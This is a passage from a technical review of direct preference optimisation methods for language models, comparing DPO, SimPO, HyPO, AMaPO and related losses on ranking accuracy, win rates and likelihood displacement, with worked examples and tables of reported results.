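Length accounts for much of the difficulty. The rejected response to the VPN question is just "You're welcome.", and no text of 150 words can compete with that on summed log-probability. If β was 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the order changed. Chen and colleagues also observe that labels tend to be less ambiguous on the easy pairs, where the chosen response is usually plainly better. (The deficits they print for the easiest pairs are hard to believe. One rejected response of five words supposedly trails by 676 nats, more than 50 per token, when a uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary would cost about 11.)

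On the three hardest pairs, the loss ended above its starting value of 0.69, so the chosen response had become less likely relative to the rejected one during training. Shrinking weights cannot explain this, because these pairs had larger weights than at the start. Interference is a likelier explanation, since all pairs update the same parameters. A loss of 3.05 means a margin of about −3, or 30 nats at β = 0.1, which is less than 0.2 nats per token for a response of this length. A slight general fall in the probability of long answers would be enough to produce that margin, regardless of the pair's own gradient.

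### Changing the reference term

If the reference term holds back the correction, changing that term should help. One can scale it down, remove it as SimPO does, or add a constraint on the order of the likelihoods, as Yang and colleagues do in constrained preference optimisation. HyPO, by Yuan and colleagues, makes a smaller change. It keeps DPO's loss for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly and sets the reference gap to zero for the rest, so the weight on a wrongly ranked pair stays above 0.5 until the model being trained ranks it correctly.

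With Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback under identical settings (β = 0.01), ranking accuracy on validation pairs was 55.9% after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% after DPO and 28.8% after HyPO. Another obvious remedy, supplementing DPO with a small fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, brought ranking accuracy only to 56.3%. So the reference term does lower ranking accuracy, but removing it where it is harmful still left about 40% of the pairs in the wrong order. HyPO also has a drawback when a label is wrong and the reference model ranked the pair correctly, because it then trains harder on the mistake than DPO would.

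#### Stronger and refreshed reference models

A better reference model has smaller deficits, so the thresholds are easier to reach. At β = 0.1, reducing c from 20 to 5 means the loss has to fall only to 0.47 instead of 0.13. But good reference models are hard to find. Yuan and colleagues measured the summed log-probabilities of three versions of Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback training pairs. Even the version trained with SimPO favoured the rejected response in about 45% of the pairs.

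Using such a model as the reference still improved the generated text. The full version of HyPO combines clipping with a SimPO-trained reference and requires every chosen response to gain an extra 10 nats. On the Llama 3 8B base model, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%, compared with 29.3% when Yuan and colleagues switched back to the ordinary reference. They do not report ranking accuracies for these versions.

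Copying the current policy into the reference model during training resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5. At β = 0.1, a pair that has moved from 20 nats behind to 10 behind has a weight of 0.27 before the reset. Afterwards it has a weight of 0.5 and only 10 nats left to make up. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, similarly justifies updating the reference between stages of increasing difficulty as a way to keep the margin in a moderate range.

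Updating the reference model between rounds of training weakens the policy's tie to the original model. If each round reached its optimum, two rounds at β = 0.1 would move the policy as far as one round at β = 0.05. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, had length-controlled win rates 1.4 to 7.5 points above DPO's on four starting models. These win rates are evidence of better text, but the comparison did not report how many rankings TR-DPO corrected.

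#### Adaptive margins

Deng and colleagues see DPO's reference term as a badly chosen target. The target is low for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, so DPO trains too little on them, and high for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly by a wide margin, so DPO trains too much on those. SimPO replaces the term with a fixed positive target for all pairs. AMaPO sets each pair's target according to how well the policy currently ranks it.

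Let r be β times the difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. In each batch of training pairs, AMaPO computes the mean μ and the standard deviation s of r. The target for a pair then follows in two steps:

γ = the larger of μ · (μ − r)/s and 0

target = β · exp(γ) if γ is above 0, and 0 otherwise

The loss is −log σ(r − target), and the gradient does not pass through the target. Suppose β is 3, near the value that worked best for Deng and colleagues, μ is 0.5 and s is 1. A wrongly ranked pair with r = −1 has γ = 0.75 and a target of about 6.4, which gives it a weight of 0.999. A correctly ranked pair with r = 1 has a target of zero and a weight of 0.27. The rule requires the batch mean μ to be positive. If μ is negative, the formula reverses the intended effect, giving the extra target to pairs above the mean and none to those below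 it.

AMaPO has no reference model and averages over tokens, so SimPO is a fairer comparison than DPO. On average, AMaPO ranked responses slightly more accurately than SimPO on RM-Bench, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.4 to 4.4 points higher. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from adapting the target. When Deng and colleagues removed the normalisation and exponential scaling, the Llama 3 8B base model's win rate fell from 26.3% to 20.7%, but the instruction-tuned version's rose from 46.1% to 47.2%. Dropping the rule that sets the target to zero for well-ranked pairs raised the instruction-tuned model's win rate further, to 48.6%.

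#### Evidence against more weight on wrong pairs

HyPO and AMaPO both train harder on pairs in the wrong order. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains less on them and also improves on DPO. It multiplies the loss by a power of the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the human choice, so pairs with a strongly negative margin count for less. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. Putting more weight on the wrongly ordered pairs instead gave worse results than ordinary DPO.

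The two methods conflict less than they seem to, because they define a wrong pair differently. Liu and colleagues judge a pair by its implicit rewards, so a pair is wrong if the policy's log-likelihood margin for the preferred response has fallen since training began, as in the VPN example. HyPO judges it by the reference model's likelihoods. If the preferred response started 20 nats behind the rejected one and is now 10 behind, the pair is wrong for HyPO and right for FocalPO, and both methods can give it useful weight in training. Pairs whose margin keeps falling may have bad labels or conflict with the rest of the data, in which case training harder on them would do damage. Liu and colleagues measured only win rates, so FocalPO may have improved the text without ranking any more pairs correctly.

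## The mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the likelihood used in generation

DPO's implicit reward measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. Generation uses only the policy's probabilities. The response with the higher implicit reward can therefore be the one the policy is less likely to generate, as in the worked example with responses of 60 and 40 tokens. Meng and colleagues suspected that this mismatch lowers the quality of text from DPO-trained models, and designed SimPO to remove it.

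After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs where the chosen response had the higher implicit reward. The model had trained on these pairs, so poor generalisation is not the cause. But the implicit reward uses summed log-probabilities and a reference model, while the average adjusts for length and uses no reference model, so the count does not separate the effect of the reference model from the effect of length.

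### SimPO's reward and target margin

SimPO's reward is the policy's own average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. With no reference model to stay close to, β only sets the scale of the reward. Its typical values of 2 to 2.5 are larger than DPO's 0.01 to 0.1, but they multiply the average log-probability per token instead of a sum. For a 200-token response, β = 2 gives each nat of the summed log-probability a weight of only 0.01.

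Meng and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and subtracted a target margin γ, so that the chosen response has to lead by a set amount. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ )

In the worked pair, the average log-probability per token after DPO training was −2.1 for the chosen response and −1.8 for the rejected one. DPO's loss on the pair had fallen to 0.313, with a gradient weight of 0.27. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the values Meng and colleagues used for their Mistral base model, SimPO's loss on the same pair is 2.31 and the weight is 0.90. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the chosen response leads by γ/β, or 0.8 nats per token. SimPO therefore still gives a large weight to a pair that has a small weight under DPO.

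Unlike DPO's loss, SimPO's is not derived from the solution of the RLHF objective, and it has no term that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy still stayed reasonably close, which Meng and colleagues attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. They caution that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

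### What length normalisation and the margin contribute

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two set-ups. In the Base set-up, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on conversations and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. In the Instruct set-up, they started from a public instruction-tuned model, sampled five responses from it for each prompt, and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They also tested SimPO on Mistral with each of its two components removed in turn. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

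| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with a target margin of zero | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

SimPO with a zero margin is the most direct test of the mismatch hypothesis because it changes only how DPO scores responses. It beats DPO by 1.7 points on the Base model and 4.1 points in the other set-up. Most of SimPO's 6.4-point lead on the Base model therefore depends on the margin.

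Removing length normalisation hurts performance far more, and the model falls below DPO in both set-ups. Chosen responses are usually longer, so their summed log-probabilities start out lower, and training has to raise the per-token probability of long text to close the gap. DPO largely avoids this problem because its reference model also gives long responses low probabilities, so taking the ratio of the two models' probabilities cancels much of the effect.

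The likelihoods after training fit this account. Meng and colleagues found that, on held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's value is close to the one before preference training. Without length normalisation, the model also tended to write long, repetitive text. Its answers were 26% longer than SimPO's on the Base model but 6% shorter on the Instruct model.

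The correlation describes how a model scores fixed responses of different lengths, and it is a poor guide to how long the model's own answers will be. DPO's correlation is higher than SimPO's, yet on the Mistral Base model, SimPO's answers to AlpacaEval prompts were 26% longer than DPO's.

### Which likelihood guides sampling

Meng and colleagues describe the average log-likelihood as approximately the metric that guides generation. This is true of some decoding methods, such as beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by average log-probability. But Meng and colleagues measured their win rates with other methods. On AlpacaEval 2 they sampled at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, where a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts, they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.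 Neither method computes the average log-likelihood of a finished response.

Responses with the same average log-probability per token can have different probabilities of being sampled. Suppose a model can give only three answers. One is a single token with probability 0.5. The other two have two tokens each, starting with a shared token of probability 0.5 and ending with one of two equally likely tokens. All three answers have an average log-probability of −0.69 per token. Yet at temperature 1 the model gives the short answer half the time and each long one a quarter of the time, in line with their summed log-probabilities.

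Converting the averages back into probabilities gives 0.5 for each answer, and these add up to 1.5. A length-normalised likelihood is therefore no longer a true probability measure, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. In this toy case we could divide by the total, but a real model has far too many possible responses to compute it. So there is no clear way to sample from the length-normalised version, as Chen and colleagues pointed out.

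In the ablation, the summed log-probability was the worst reward, even though it is the exact log of the chance of sampling a response at temperature 1. This suggests that matching the score to generation is not what improved the text. However, the comparison is fair only if β suited the sums, and a β of 2 would be at least twenty times too large by DPO's standards. The average log-probability is loosely related to generation, since a response with a high average consists mostly of tokens the model is likely to pick. But greedy decoding never produces a response that contains even one token that isn't the model's first choice, however high the response's average.

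Some papers nonetheless treat the two likelihood rankings as one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats the claim that SimPO's reward ranks responses in the same order as their likelihood at generation time. This holds by definition for the average log-probability per token, but not for the probability of sampling the whole response. The equivalence that Deng and colleagues assume rests on the argument that SimPO applies only linear or monotonic functions to the log-probabilities. That argument would work if both responses went through the same function, but SimPO multiplies the log-probability of the preferred response by β/|y_w| and that of the rejected response by β/|y_l|. The rankings are therefore guaranteed to match only for responses of equal length.

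### Other methods without a reference model

Methods before SimPO also scored responses by the policy's own likelihood. RRHF uses the average log-probability, as SimPO does, while SLiC-HF and CPO use the sum. Meng and colleagues tuned all three and found that they did worse than DPO on length-controlled win rate in every setup.

| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
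|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO (range) | 9.8–11.6% | 23.8–25.3% | 10.8–12.3% | 26.9–31.3% |

RRHF is the most informative of the three because, like SimPO, it scores responses by average likelihood. Its win rate on the Mistral Base model was only 11.6%, so this way of scoring is not enough to beat DPO. Results are more mixed on Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length. There, all three methods beat DPO's 16.3% on Mistral Instruct. CPO reached 22.6% with much longer answers, while RRHF reached 18.1% with answers about as long as DPO's.

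Unlike SimPO, these three methods also add an imitation term that trains the model to reproduce the chosen response, as in ordinary fine-tuning. This may explain much of their deficit. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 Instruct fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar effect with ORPO, another method without a reference model. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO reached 24.1% without its imitation term and 13.4% with it.

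The term can hurt DPO as well. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) added it to DPO on three models, and the length-controlled win rate fell on all of them, most sharply on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 21.7% to 4.1%. So the weak results of RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO do not rule out a benefit from matching the score to the policy's likelihood, but they show that other parts of the loss can easily outweigh any such benefit.

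Win rate also doesn't measure the mathematical ability that the imitation term helps preserve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 68.7% before preference training, 64.1% after SimPO with the term, and 55.7% after SimPO without it.

### Better rankings with worse text

Varying SimPO's target margin, γ, provides a more direct test. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability times a positive constant, so its reward accuracy equals length-normalised ranking accuracy. Meng and colleagues found that as they increased γ, this accuracy kept rising on held-out pairs, while the length-controlled win rate rose and then fell. Past that peak, models trained with larger margins ranked responses better by average log-probability, the quantity that is supposed to guide generation, but wrote worse answers. The larger margins also lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses,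 which may partly explain the decline.

Ranking accuracy and win rate sometimes move together. When Deng and colleagues varied β in AMaPO, which also scores responses by average log-probability, the two rose and then fell together. A larger β in AMaPO also enlarges the target for badly ranked pairs. Whether better ranking comes with better text therefore depends on which setting produced the improvement.

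The best margin varies too. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5, SimPO worked best with a γ/β ratio of 0.8 at 7 billion parameters and 0.05 at 14 billion. *Dr. SoW* (2024), which trained models on automatically labelled pairs, found that the ratio had little effect and fixed it at 0.3. It also reports that SimPO's training was so unstable that each dataset needed a new search over learning rates and β.

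Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's reward accuracy on held-out pairs is consistently higher than DPO's, and suggest that this leads to better text. But they measure DPO's accuracy by implicit reward and SimPO's by average log-probability, so the difference does not show how much better SimPO ranks responses by likelihood.

### Controlled comparisons

Evidence that models trained with SimPO write better text than those trained with DPO should come from more than one group. Deng and colleagues also compare the two methods, but their win rates for both are identical to those of Meng and colleagues in all four set-ups, so the comparison adds no independent evidence.

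Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, starting each from the same fine-tuned model and using the same preference data. They removed the imitation terms from ORPO and ASFT and tried at least six values of β for each method. They distinguish pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, from pointwise losses, which independently push the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard and for Llama 3.2 3B on summaries of Reddit posts.

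| Method | Type of loss | Reference model | Arena-Hard (8B) | Summaries (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | No | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 15.2% | 91.4% |
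| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 13.5% | 87.2% |

On the summaries, nearly all methods did equally well. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise matters more than the choice of score. The two pairwise methods without a reference model did slightly better than the two with one, but the confidence intervals extend about two points either side, so those for SimPO and DPO overlap. ASFT also has no reference model, and it came last. On Mistral 7B, SimPO was best on Arena-Hard, but IPO, which uses a reference model, had the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

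SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is 2.5 points here, compared with 7.5 in the similar Llama 3 Base set-up of Meng and colleagues. The tuning of DPO may account for part of the difference. Meng and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, while Gorbatovski and colleagues went down to 0.001 and got the best results at 0.003 for Llama 8B and 0.005 for Mistral. (SimPO had a narrower search in one respect, with a single learning rate on the Llama 8B model.)

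A small β also makes it easier to correct rankings that the reference model gets wrong. By the threshold in the previous section, if the preferred response starts 64 nats behind the rejected one, the loss must fall to 0.002 to correct the ranking at β = 0.1, but only to 0.60 at β = 0.003, which is not far below its starting value. Tuning DPO well may therefore reduce the mismatch somewhat without changing its formula.

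Better preference labels also narrow the difference between DPO and SimPO. When Meng and colleagues relabelled their Llama 3 Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO still led 53.7% to 48.2% on length-controlled win rate because its answers were shorter.

The order can even reverse depending on the starting model. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with DPO, SimPO and a modified version of each. The modified DPO, called N-DPO, averages over tokens. Both modified versions add a penalty when the combined per-token likelihood of the two responses drifts from its value under the reference model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

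| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| SimPO | 26.3% | 26.7% | 5.2% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| N-SimPO | 26.1% | 25.5% | 8.7% |

SimPO clearly beats DPO on Llama and clearly loses to it on OLMo. The smallest learning rate, margin and β worked best for SimPO on OLMo, which Im and colleagues take as a sign that larger SimPO updates do not help that model. Reward accuracy on UltraFeedback follows the same pattern, with SimPO about 1.5 points above DPO on Mistral and Llama and 11 points below it on OLMo. N-DPO, which keeps the reference model, beats DPO on all three models and closes more than half of the gap between DPO and SimPO on Mistral and Llama.

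### Keeping the reference model and averaging over tokens

Several recent training recipes use only the length normalisation from SimPO's design. Length-normalised DPO keeps the ratio to the reference model but averages it over tokens:

−log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − (β / |y_l|) · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that SimPO can be seen as having a uniform reference model. Such a model gives every token the same probability, so its average log-probability is the same for all responses and cancels from the formula above. The formula then reduces to SimPO with a target margin of zero. The two methods therefore both correct for length but differ in the reference model and the margin.

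Length-normalised DPO still has the original mismatch. In the worked pair, training raised the chosen response's average log-probability per token from −2.2 to −2.1 and lowered the rejected response's from −1.7 to −1.8. With β = 5, a common setting for this loss, the margin is 5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.0. The margin and the loss of 0.313 are the same as under ordinary DPO, and the rejected response is still likelier per token. If this mismatch were DPO's main limitation, length normalisation should help little.

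DPO or its length-normalised variant has outperformed SimPO in two comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced a family of open models, tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, and *Tulu 3* adopted it for the 8B and 70B models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO with SimPO on the fine-tuned 8B model from that family, using the same preference data for both. DPO averaged 63.4 over eleven benchmarks and SimPO 62.4. The gap was wider on AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4. The SimPO runs covered four combinations of β and γ and four learning rates, so a lack of tuning is not an obvious explanation for its lower scores.

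*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared preference datasets, following the Tulu recipe on eight open models with β = 5 for seven and 0.5 for the smallest. It describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, which is wrong for the original loss because that sums over tokens. Its runs used the explicitly normalised version.

Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) still used the recipe in *Limite 1B*, applying it to a small model for mathematical reasoning, with a frozen reference model, β = 5 and 140 updates of 128 pairs each. They averaged the log-ratios to keep the preference signal from favouring shorter or longer responses.

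## Where probability goes when the reward margin grows

DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO score responses differently, but each loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Training can widen that difference by raising the probability of the chosen response, by lowering that of the rejected one, or by lowering both, with the rejected one falling faster. The loss does not determine which of these happens, or how the probabilities of other possible responses change.

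### What a pairwise loss leaves open

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the chosen response, 0.30 to the rejected response, and 0.40 to all other responses combined. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Both responses fall | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Chosen response rises | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

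Either way, the chosen response ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one, and with β = 0.1 DPO's loss is 0.585. But if both probabilities fall, the model generates the chosen response a third as often as before, and 89% of its generations are other responses, whose quality the preference pair doesn't measure.

The RLHF objective does distinguish the two results. It averages the reward over the policy's own responses, so the reward model would also score the responses in the 89%. The KL penalty differs too. It is 0.57 nats if both responses lose probability and 0.22 if the chosen response gains it, assuming the other responses keep their relative proportions. DPO's loss drops this information when Z(x), the term that sets the probabilities' overall level, cancels. As *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, a response that never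 appears in the dataset gets no preference signal.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive down the probability of both responses. Displacement may not appear early in training. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text, where the chosen response's implicit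 reward declined markedly after step 1,000.

Real responses are far less likely than those in the table. The chosen response in the earlier worked pair had a log-probability of −132 before training, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷. Reducing that to zero would free a negligible amount of probability for other responses. Displacement matters because the probabilities of similar responses tend to move together, so a whole family of responses can become less likely, such as all the ways of declining a request.

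### Why chosen responses lose probability

Some researchers argue that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Over such samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews this argument.

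In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), the log-probability of chosen responses fell during DPO on school mathematics problems, especially when the model had first trained on those responses. But this fall is not inevitable, because chosen responses are not a random sample from the reference model. Razin and colleagues found that chosen responses could also become less likely in models without this earlier fine-tuning, and that they became more likely on some sets of preference pairs.

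The overlap between the two responses explains more of the variation. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. For a small step, the changes are therefore proportional to

chosen: |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − |g_l|²

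If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their inner product is 1.2, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.2 and the rejected one's by −2.8. The gap grows by 2.6 even though both responses become less likely. If the lengths are swapped, both become more likely. Each change depends on both gradients, which *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls gradient entanglement. The paper proposes weighting the two log-probabilities differently so that the chosen one rises and the rejected one falls. In the first example, doubling the weight on the chosen response turns the changes into +0.8 and −1.6.

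Razin and colleagues derived a similar quantity that needs no gradients. At each position in a text, the network condenses everything so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

This score takes the expression for the change in the chosen response's probability, reverses its sign and replaces the gradients with embeddings, so a high score predicts that the probability will fall. The derivation treats the embeddings as freely adjustable and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, although a sizeable minority of those coefficients are negative.

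The score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. In every model they tested, chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier suggestion for spotting troublesome pairs, did not predict displacement.

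In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is also often the longer one. Almost all of the embeddings have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the lost probability to the softmax function, which turns the model's token scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one. A gradient step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability also raises the score of each other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

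The table shows the result of one step of size 1 on the scores of four tokens.

| Token | Before | Rejected pushed down | Rejected pushed down and chosen pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 80% | 89.3% | 68.6% |
| Chosen | 10% | 5.5% | 23.3% |
| Another | 9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Lowering a token that had only 1% probability reduces the chosen token's probability by almost half. But DPO also raises the chosen token directly, and the last column shows that this more than offsets the squeeze. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can never lose probability in this simple setting, where responses are single tokens and the hidden embedding stays fixed, and conclude that squeezing alone does not explain displacement. In longer responses, the direct increase may not offset the squeeze. Once the two responses diverge, DPO lowers the rejected tokens in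 a context that never occurs in the chosen response, so it does not directly raise any chosen token there to offset the squeeze.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text, and all of these fell during DPO. But the summed log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The model had become much more certain of its top choices, even though these need not form a good answer, and this certainty may make it repeat phrases.

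The squeeze is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, as is common in off-policy data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images, attributing the effect to easy negatives, which are rejected responses whose gradients remain too large even though the loss on the pair is small. The similarity account covers a different case. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, described below, displacement was severe even with on-policy pairs, which often consisted of two similar refusals.

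### When displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues first ran DPO on the simplest case, a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Their analysis suggests this happened because a token's gain depends on how well its vector in the output layer matches the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and what remains can favour "Yes".

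However, the reversal was brief. After 5 steps "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points, but by step 25 almost all of that gain had moved to " no" and " No", which differ from the chosen token only in spacing or capitalization. Similarly, when Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 while the probability of other spellings of "yes" rose. Neither ranking accuracy nor the probability of the chosen token would distinguish these harmless shifts from a real change of meaning.

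The refusal experiment is stronger evidence of harm. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 370 unsafe requests, and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. The only purpose of the training was to make the models refuse, but after one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

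Open-ended requests have many acceptable answers, so probability displaced from the chosen response can more easily go to another good one. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models. Their win probability was highest when the chosen responses had a middling likelihood. The widest gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses did not give the best text.

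Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimisation. In their account, a slight fall in chosen likelihood gives more probability to alternatives, so the model's answers become more varied and generalise better. A larger fall makes tokens that people do not want more likely. But models with higher chosen likelihoods scored better at factual recall on two sets of trivia questions, so whether displacement looks harmful depends partly on the test.

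The evidence is correlational. The data points are checkpoints from runs with different settings, so likelihood varies along with β and the amount of training. A curve always fits such points at least as well as a straight line, but here it cut the typical error by about a quarter.

The entropy and combined probability of the ten most likely next tokens also helped locate the point where quality began to drop. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads probability over those tokens. Under DPO and IPO, it first rose and then fell, often peaking at the same point as win probability. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, which made the output more random.

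### Protecting the chosen response

#### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy is to add a likelihood term to the loss, like the imitation term in RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO. One version is −(α/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x), where α sets its strength. In the three-outcome example, −log π(y_w | x) is 2.30 if the probabilities of both responses fall and 0.69 if the probability of the chosen one rises, so the two results no longer have the same loss.

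*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* found the negative log-likelihood term necessary for its method, which raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 55.6% to 81.6%. The term accounts for only part of that gain, which came over several rounds of training. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same loss and also reports that it beat plain DPO.

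Im and colleagues found that the term can hurt DPO substantially on open-ended prompts. Shi and colleagues found that the term made little difference to win probability when it barely changed the chosen responses' likelihood, and that raising that likelihood too far could lower performance.

As Shi and colleagues describe it, DPO-Positive adds a term to the margin to keep the chosen response's likelihood high relative to the reference model. A penalty of log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x) ) has this effect if it applies only when positive, meaning when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the example, it would subtract 1.10 from the log-ratio gap of 2.30 if both responses become less likely, and nothing if the chosen one becomes more likely. If a slight fall in likelihood does improve open-ended text, the penalty could also prevent some useful changes.

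#### Changing the data

In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared the added term with two changes to the data. One kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The other replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones, each containing a refusal and a compliant answer. The table gives the mean change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

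| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

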